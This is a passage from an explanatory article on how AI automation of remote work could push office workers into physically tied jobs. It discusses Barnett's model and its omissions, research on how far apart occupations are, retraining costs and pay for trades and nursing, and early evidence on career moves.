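Pay for physically tied work rises in every column, and most in the middle one. When the elasticity is low, output grows too little to raise pay as much, and when it is high, AI can substitute for most physical work, so plumbers and nurses are not very scarce. Pay for remote work falls to less than a thousandth of its old level in the first column, but by only about a tenth in the last.

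The last column looks best for office workers, since even those who stay in office work keep most of their pay. But 96% of all income then goes to remote work, nearly all of which AI does. The gains would go mainly to the AI's owners, and other people's living standards would depend on how much of that income reached them.

Workers' moves between jobs account for over 40% of the growth in output if the elasticity is 0.5, but make almost no difference if it is 10.

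### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out capital. If 17 people joined every 66 already doing physical work, they would need vans, tools and hospital wards, and each worker would produce less until someone paid for those. AI also needs equipment. Barnett calculates that ten billion digital workers running around the clock would need roughly 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the formula leaves out their cost.

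It also assumes that only people, not robots, supply $N$. The higher pay would therefore last only until machines could do the same jobs. That will probably happen much sooner for warehouse pickers than for plumbers.

The model's most serious omission may be limited demand. It assumes that people buy everything the economy produces, so newcomers barely lower the pay of those already in the trade. With an elasticity of 0.5, physically tied pay rises 2.3 times whether half of the displaced workers move or none do. Real plumbers have a limited number of customers, some of whom are office workers who might lose their jobs.

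Barnett thinks even his optimistic estimate is conservative, partly because it leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research and so raise productivity in physical work too.

Finally, the formula assumes that a former lawyer is as productive as an experienced nurse from the first day. If the people who moved were only 70% as productive as others in physical work, output in the first column would rise 1.8 times instead of 1.9. The loss of skill therefore has little effect on total output, but it matters a great deal to the person who has to start again.

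### How far apart office and manual skills are

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, measured the distance between occupations. German surveys asked workers whether they did each of 19 tasks, such as repairing, bookkeeping or teaching. With $q_j$ for the share of workers in one occupation who do task $j$, and $q'_j$ for the share in another, the distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_j q_j q'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2 \, \sum_j q'^2_j}}$$

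It is 0 if the two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have none in common. Here is an example with three tasks and invented shares:

| Task | Accountant | Financial analyst | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Organizing | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Repairing | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Distance from the accountant | 0 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

In a 2008 draft of the article, Gathmann and Schönberg reported an average distance of 0.24. The most distant move in their data was from banker to unskilled construction worker. People mostly moved to similar occupations, and their moves became shorter as they gained experience, especially among university graduates.

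The draft also estimates that a graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation would take a pay cut of 12.3% if the move to a new occupation was among the closest tenth, and 30.1% if it was among the most distant tenth. An $80,000 salary would fall to about $70,000 in the first case and $56,000 in the second.

These figures come from the estimated value of different kinds of experience. They leave out what workers lose by leaving a job that happened to suit them, so the true pay cut is probably larger. The data cover West German men who started work between 1975 and 2001. For today's office workers, the gap between the two losses is a better guide than either number.

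Fan reaches a similar conclusion for 306 US occupations, compared by how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill they need. If pay in one occupation rises 1% relative to another, its employment relative to the other rises about 4.8% if both rely on cognitive skills, but only about 1.1% if they rely on different kinds of skill. These figures measure how readily workers move between occupations, whereas Barnett's elasticity measures how readily employers replace one kind of work with another.

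With Barnett's elasticity of 10, pay in physically tied work relative to remote work rises to about 1.55 times its starting level. On Fan's estimate, about three in ten remote workers would then move, not half. In the other two columns, the pay gap becomes so large that nearly everyone would want to move, but we can't use Fan's estimate to predict how many would manage it, because it comes from the much smaller pay changes of 1980 to 2000.

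Fan also finds that changing occupation recovered only about 20% of the pay that workers lost to earlier automation, because the jobs that were easiest to move into used similar skills and were also threatened by machines. Data analysts face the same problem with AI, since their nearest alternatives, financial analysis and market research, are exposed to it too. Displaced office workers therefore have to choose between a similar job that keeps most of their pay but is exposed to AI, and a very different one that is safer but pays them as beginners.

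### How long it takes to qualify, and what the work pays

The table gives typical US entry routes and official median pay for May 2024, rounded.

| Job | Usual way in | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | Short training on the job | $35,000 |
| Nursing assistant | A course of at least 75 hours, then a test | $40,000 |
| Electrician | Paid apprenticeship of four or five years, and a licence in most places | $62,000 |
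| Registered nurse | Degree of two to four years, or 12 to 18 months for people who already have one, and a licence | $94,000 |

For comparison, secretaries earned about $47,000, accountants $82,000 and software developers $133,000. A secretary would take a pay cut in the two jobs that people can start quickly, and would get a raise in the other two, but only after years of training. A software developer would take a pay cut in all four.

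Suppose a secretary trains as an electrician and earns, on average, 65% of a qualified electrician's pay, or about $40,000 a year, during a five-year apprenticeship. The secretary gives up roughly $34,000 over those five years, then earns $15,000 a year more than in the old job, and so breaks even a little over seven years after starting. Someone who starts at 30 has decades left to benefit from the higher pay, while someone who starts at 58 doesn't break even until 65.

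An accountant would give up more than $200,000 over the same five years and earn $20,000 a year less afterwards. These losses assume the accountant could have kept the old job. If AI had cut the pay of the accountant's best remaining office job to $45,000, the apprenticeship would pay off in about six and a half years. Whether moving makes sense therefore depends on how bad the remaining office jobs are, which few people can know in advance.

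Not everyone can afford five years on reduced pay. Wangers (2026), in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of This*, argues that advice to "learn a trade" does not address the financial and emotional strain of changing careers. Trade work can also cause injuries. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, cites a study that found 105 over-exertion injuries that required time off per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 across construction. In *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026), Jesse Smith, who began as an apprentice more than 30 years ago, recalls older tradesmen urging apprentices to quit construction and go back to school. He also points out that graduates still earn more than people without degrees, partly because of the degree itself.

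The US construction trades also employ few women, who hold only about one in 25 jobs there but make up most of the exposed workers least able to cope with losing a job. These women are more likely to move into nursing and care work, where the jobs that are quickest to enter pay the least.

### Are there enough openings?

*There's Still a Heavy Demand for Workers. It's in Blue-Collar Jobs* (Money Talks News, 2026) cites a report which estimates that US employers will need 1.7 million skilled-trade workers a year through 2035, and that training programmes may supply barely half of them. That would leave about 850,000 jobs unfilled each year, or nearly 8 million from 2027 to 2035. Under Barnett's assumption, 17% of about 160 million workers, or 27 million people, would move into physically tied work. The unfilled trade jobs alone could employ fewer than a third of them.

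*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a less extreme forecast. It estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. Much of the job growth would be in health care, construction and management, and most of it in better-paid occupations. But about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and only about one in seven of the workers who have to move, or 1.6 million, could do so with little or no retraining. On these figures, the main obstacle is getting qualified, since the jobs themselves would exist.

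Some of the demand for tradespeople may not last. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) attributes the demand to the construction of data centres, solar installations and housing, and to older workers retiring. Retirements will continue whatever happens to AI, but data centre construction could slow before someone starting a five-year apprenticeship now finishes it.

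The evidence on pay and hiring is mixed. Annie Lowrey, a journalist quoted by Alter, reports that in many regions blue-collar workers early in their careers earn six figures, and that high-school graduates are now unemployed for shorter periods than college graduates. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that total employment was flat in November and changed little in every major industry, including construction and health care. One month of data is weak evidence, however, and unemployment was only 4.0%.

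Health care seems to offer more security after a job loss. In January 2026, three quarters of long-serving workers who had lost jobs in health care and social assistance were working again, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Three-fourths of long-tenured workers displaced from jobs in health care*. Nearly two thirds of all long-serving displaced workers were. Part of the difference may reflect who works in health care, and many health care workers already had the licences that a newcomer would need.

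### Who has moved so far

Young people are the most visible group moving into this work. Yoder describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who saw ChatGPT take over tasks from his summer internship and went into teaching instead. Enrolment at his programme, Teach for America, rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, and applications to another teacher training programme rose by 30% in 2026. The number of registered apprentices aged 24 and under grew by 20% from 2022 to 2024. Yoder notes that researchers know little about how many people are retraining because of AI. The building boom could explain the rise in apprentices just as well, and most of that rise came before AI agents spread at work.

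Worrying about losing a job is more common than moving into physically tied work. Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026), a report on the popularity of trade schools, cites a survey by the payroll company ADP in which only 22% of frequent AI users aged 27 to 39 thought their jobs were safe.

Experienced office workers mostly stay in office work. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs* (2025) found that the US workers most exposed to AI were less likely than in 2018 to move to a less exposed occupation from one year to the next. Magrini's *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* used millions of online professional profiles to compare the next jobs of software engineers, translators and search-engine specialists in 2023–2026 with those in 2019–2022. In all three groups, the most common next job was in the same occupation. Half of the software engineers who moved took another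 software engineering job, and that share has hardly changed. But a software engineer who becomes an electrician may stop updating an online profile, so these profiles probably miss some people who left.

More people are changing careers than before, though not necessarily for physical work. According to figures from the data company Revelio Labs, reported by Learning News, 38.5% of US workers who changed jobs in 2025 also changed job category, up from 35% in 2019. AI roles have become a popular destination, and Revelio Labs finds that the people taking them come mostly from academia, research and data analysis. The recruitment company LHH (2026) analysed 418,000 layoffs and found that 58% of the workers moved to a different job function, but this can include moves between office jobs, such as from accounting to sales.

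Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied US workers in highly exposed occupations from 2018 to 2024. Of those who left an occupation that the government expected to shrink, 38% went to another shrinking one, about 35% to a stable one and 28% to a growing one. The paper's headline claim is that such workers are 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one. That figure is an odds ratio relative to people who left stable occupations, and it makes shrinking occupations look much harder to escape than these shares do. Moving to a growing occupation had a modest benefit. Among mid-career workers with a high-school education, 43% of those who moved from a shrinking to a growing occupation entered a better-paid one, compared with 30% of those who moved between two shrinking ones.

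All of this describes a period when few people had to move. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8%. If those occupations had grown as fast as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs, roughly an eighth of the yearly shortage in the skilled trades. At that rate, the trades would have room for everyone who wanted to move and could afford the training.
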